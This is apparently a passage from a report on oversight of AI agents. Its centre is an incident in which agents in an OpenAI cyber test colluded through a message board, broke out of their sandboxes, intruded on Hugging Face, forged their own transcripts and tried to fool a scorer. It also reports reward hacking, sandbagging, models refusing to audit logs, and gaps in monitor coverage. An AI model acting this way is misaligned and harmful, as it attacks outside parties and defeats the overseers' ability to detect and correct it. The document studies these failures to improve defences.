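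The group soon worked much like a designed multi-agent system. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents put most of their effort into fooling the test's automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

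A monitor that read the board or the agents' reasoning would have had plenty of evidence, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrote openly about cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents that planned to falsify their records wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people. The agents were much less discreet than the colluders in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, though many of their messages were in a dense shorthand that investigators struggled to follow without context.

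### What alerted people

OpenAI did have a monitor that read agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But it had concentrated on agents doing internal coding work, not on research workloads such as this test. The signals that reached people came from elsewhere:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found an earlier message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
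| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the shared software service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, shut the service down and rebuilt it with tighter limits; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

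An internal team had also seen an agent using a message board in late May. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to contain them.

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and it did not give a false-positive rate. A monitor sensitive enough to catch this behaviour might also have raised many alarms about harmless research.

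An earlier alarm might not have changed the outcome either. By June 27, responders already knew agents were using an improvised board, and the test continued. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. A monitor's recall doesn't measure whether people act on its alarms.

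OpenAI has since begun paging staff at any hour for the most severe alarms. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they should pause the activity. In June, the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. Pausing by default is safer, but false alarms that staff can't rule out in time will interrupt legitimate work. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

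### Reading the record afterwards

Investigators then faced the same problem as monitors, but with much more text. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent transcripts, most very long and often many millions of tokens, and 1.2 million entries from the board, which they reassembled into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, often in large teams of subagents.

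OpenAI gave the investigators free credits for its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or around $300 per transcript. That total also includes analysing the board and repeating some of the work. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few operators could afford to examine ordinary traffic this closely.

The AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified records found 96 transcripts but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. The analysts also wrote more than a thousand pages of reports, often without highlighting the most important findings, so checking their work became a large task.

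The analysts' judgement was sometimes worse than their fact-finding. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A monitor that does this could accept one colluder's approval as permission for another.

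GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it was protecting other agents. They didn't catch any analyst lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer might have reduced this risk, though it wouldn't have fixed the ordinary mistakes. The investigators believe a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of those mistakes, but they also say the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

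In one check that didn't depend on the analysts' judgement, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Some of the activity was missing from the transcripts because restarts had wiped recent history.

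The surviving transcripts weren't entirely accurate. In about 7% of them, an agent had made the record show a command or output that differed from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind of forgery, and they acknowledge that they could have missed better ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found the forgeries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means different logs.

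### How reliably AI audits AI

Because of these difficulties, Hall and Thompson (2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*) tested AI auditors on records that people had already labelled. They used METR's MALT dataset, which contains transcripts of advanced models working on software and research tasks. Each auditor had to identify reward hacking, which is cheating to get a good score, and sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability.

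METR (2025) had run the same test a year earlier. It reported that the best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, and caught 80–90% of the misbehaviour at a 5% false-positive rate. Hall and Thompson kept their prompt as close to METR's as they could. They reran two of the models METR had tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

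At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor recognised, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming problem. It found that its system shared some code with the grading program, and changed that code so every answer would pass.

Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in what the agent produces, such as the altered grading code. An agent that sandbags, or deliberately holds back, may just hand in weaker work. METR found that monitors needed to read the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but that reading it made little difference for reward hacking. The planner's operator could therefore have trouble noticing when a vendor agent sandbags, because another company's agent won't normally share its reasoning.

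The sandbagging figure is also less certain than the other one. Most examples came from models instructed to sabotage their task, and the researchers then edited those instructions out of the recorded reasoning. Models that sandbag without being told to may leave different traces. METR notes that the dataset has few natural examples of misbehaviour and that these lack variety. The dataset also covers agents working on tasks, so it doesn't show how well an auditor would follow a conversation among hundreds of agents.

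Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to judge the logs. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would probably have avoided the refusals. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters similarly interfered with the Hugging Face investigators' analysis until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Operators should check that a new model will judge the logs before relying on it as a monitor.

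Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors like these can't be relied on to catch nearly every case, because of the false alarms, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of the total can correct for false alarms. If *q* is the share of runs that the auditor flags, *R* its recall and *F* its false-positive rate, then the share of runs with real misbehaviour is

π = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

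Suppose an auditor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 8% of runs. The estimated share of bad runs is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, even though nobody knows which of the flagged runs are bad. The estimate is only accurate if the false-positive rate is. If the true rate on this traffic were 7%, the estimate would fall to 1.4%. The method therefore works best for fairly common misbehaviour and would be of little use for estimating how often agents collude, if collusion is rare.

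### What share of the traffic reaches the monitor

A monitor can only catch misbehaviour in the traffic it receives. If misbehaviour is equally common in the traffic it doesn't receive, the share it catches overall is its coverage multiplied by its recall. For example, a monitor with 80% recall that receives 75% of the traffic catches 60% of all misbehaviour.

Outsiders rarely get to measure coverage, but *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an attempt. From July 21 to August 11, one METR employee and one Redwood employee examined the system OpenAI uses to look for misbehaviour by its internal agents. They could read the company's code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

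*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports estimates of how much internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents using OpenAI's general interface for running models, the estimate is roughly 75–94% of internal traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, though METR considers this range very uncertain in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the estimate is 99.2% of internal traffic.

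Eligible traffic doesn't always reach the monitor. A gap that OpenAI's staff had already identified, and fixed during the exercise, probably left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July, which would put actual coverage at about 89%. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI had given a figure of around 99.9% for its internal coding traffic. The two figures may be based on different definitions or periods, but the difference is large enough to justify an outside count.

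The missing traffic may also be riskier than the rest. When the exercise began, the monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The problem developed in these runs, even if they were a small part of all traffic. OpenAI traced the first improvised message boards to training runs in May, and found that agents shared unintended data with each other much more often as one such run went on.

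The team also found several weaknesses that agents could, in principle, have used to avoid or disable monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. All these findings describe the system as of July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

Coverage figures don't measure how quickly anyone reads what the monitor flags. According to Help Net Security's report on an analysis by University of Oxford and SaferAI researchers, OpenAI's monitor reviewed coding sessions about 30 minutes after they ended. At Anthropic, reviewers read about thirty summaries a week. With a 30-minute delay, a risk score can arrive after someone has approved the agent's code. The same delay would still have left time to intervene in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator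 access across several systems.

### Why deployed error rates are hard to know

According to Cross, OpenAI's figures indicate that the same monitor produced an error on fewer than 0.2% of requests. This appears to count how often the monitor failed to run properly. It isn't a miss rate, because a monitor can run properly and still approve an attack.

Miss rates from working systems are harder to get. Anthropic's figure for its check in Claude Code comes from a small sample, and OpenAI's count of alerts doesn't show how many incidents its monitor missed. To estimate that number, someone has to review traffic the monitor didn't flag, or plant test attacks and count how many it catches.

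Random checks of the conversations a monitor passed have limited power when incidents are rare. A reviewer who reads 300 of these conversations and finds no problems can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all passed conversations contain one. If the monitor passed a million conversations, about 10,000 could still contain problems. Planted attacks give a firmer estimate of recall with less reading, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

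### What outside evaluators can verify

Coverage is the easiest property for an outsider to check because it mostly involves counting. METR recommends keeping a record of all the work a developer's models do and comparing it with the monitor's log. If the servers processed a million requests in a day and the monitor logged 930,000, the developer has to account for the other 70,000. METR also wants unmonitored requests to require explicit approval, and wants monitors to check agents at regular intervals instead of waiting for them to finish a turn.

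A monitor that receives everything may still fail to recognise misbehaviour. The evaluators confirmed that OpenAI's monitor receives nearly all the information the agent receives, and that it is prompted to look for scheming, sabotage, deception and data theft. But they mainly examined coverage and whether agents could disable the monitor. Measuring recall would require a separate test, which the developer would need to repeat whenever the agents change. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one.

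Evaluators also need reason to trust the monitor and its records. The Hugging Face investigators had trouble with both, since their AI analysts might have been deceptive and some of the transcripts contained forgeries. Comparing the analysts' findings with a second record, as the investigators did with the 100 messages, partly addresses this, but only if the same agents can't alter both records.

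The public has to trust the evaluators. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators, unlike in some earlier reviews, couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators expect future exercises to be more transparent. Some secrecy is reasonable when a report describes ways around a monitor, but that isn't a reason to keep readers from knowing how much was left out.

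Such checks go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed internal agents with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

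### Network logs and access limits

Inc. Russia reports that the technology writer Simon Willison prefers detailed logs of network activity, analysed with conventional tools, to AI monitors. He worries that a hostile model could suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. A network log records which systems an agent contacted, regardless of what the agent writes about its intentions.

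The incident partly supports him. The alarms on June 27 and July 19 came from security tools, not from anything that read the agents' messages. But network monitoring didn't stop the attack while it was under way, and the June alert showed only that something was scanning the network. Responders had to investigate further to find the message board. Logs and message monitors provide different evidence, so an operator has good reason to keep both.

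The agents must also be unable to tamper with the records. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this problem with an economic model of audits. In the standard theory, an agent has no incentive to cheat if the expected penalty is larger than the gain, so rare audits can work if the penalty is high. Suppose cheating gains an agent 1 point in training and auditors check one run in a hundred. A penalty above 100 points is then enough to deter cheating. If the agent can destroy the evidence nine times out of ten, the penalty must exceed 1,000 points, and if it can always destroy the evidence, no penalty is large enough.

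In the paper's model, stronger auditing also leads the agents it doesn't deter to hide their violations better. Something similar happened in ExploitGym. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their work into defeating that check, which OpenAI had never implemented. The paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed, and real agents may not weigh penalties as the model assumes. Its advice about protecting evidence is still sound. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the service that hosted their board, so they could probably have edited or deleted its messages, though the investigators think it unlikely that they did.

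Access limits can prevent harm even when nobody recognises an attack. Avery Pennarun, head of the network company Tailscale, told Inc. Russia that agents need the same kind of access control as ordinary users. OpenAI is now restricting its research systems to a short list of approved destinations and blocking high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly through shared services. It enforces these limits in separate layers that the agents' own environment can't change. It has also removed the software service that the agents misused.

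The original sandboxes had network limits too, and the agents got around them by exploiting flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Several independent limits are harder to defeat than one, but each can have its own flaws. An operator also can't block every channel in a system whose agents have to cooperate. The travel planner must be able to write to the vendor, and a network log would show only that it sent a message.
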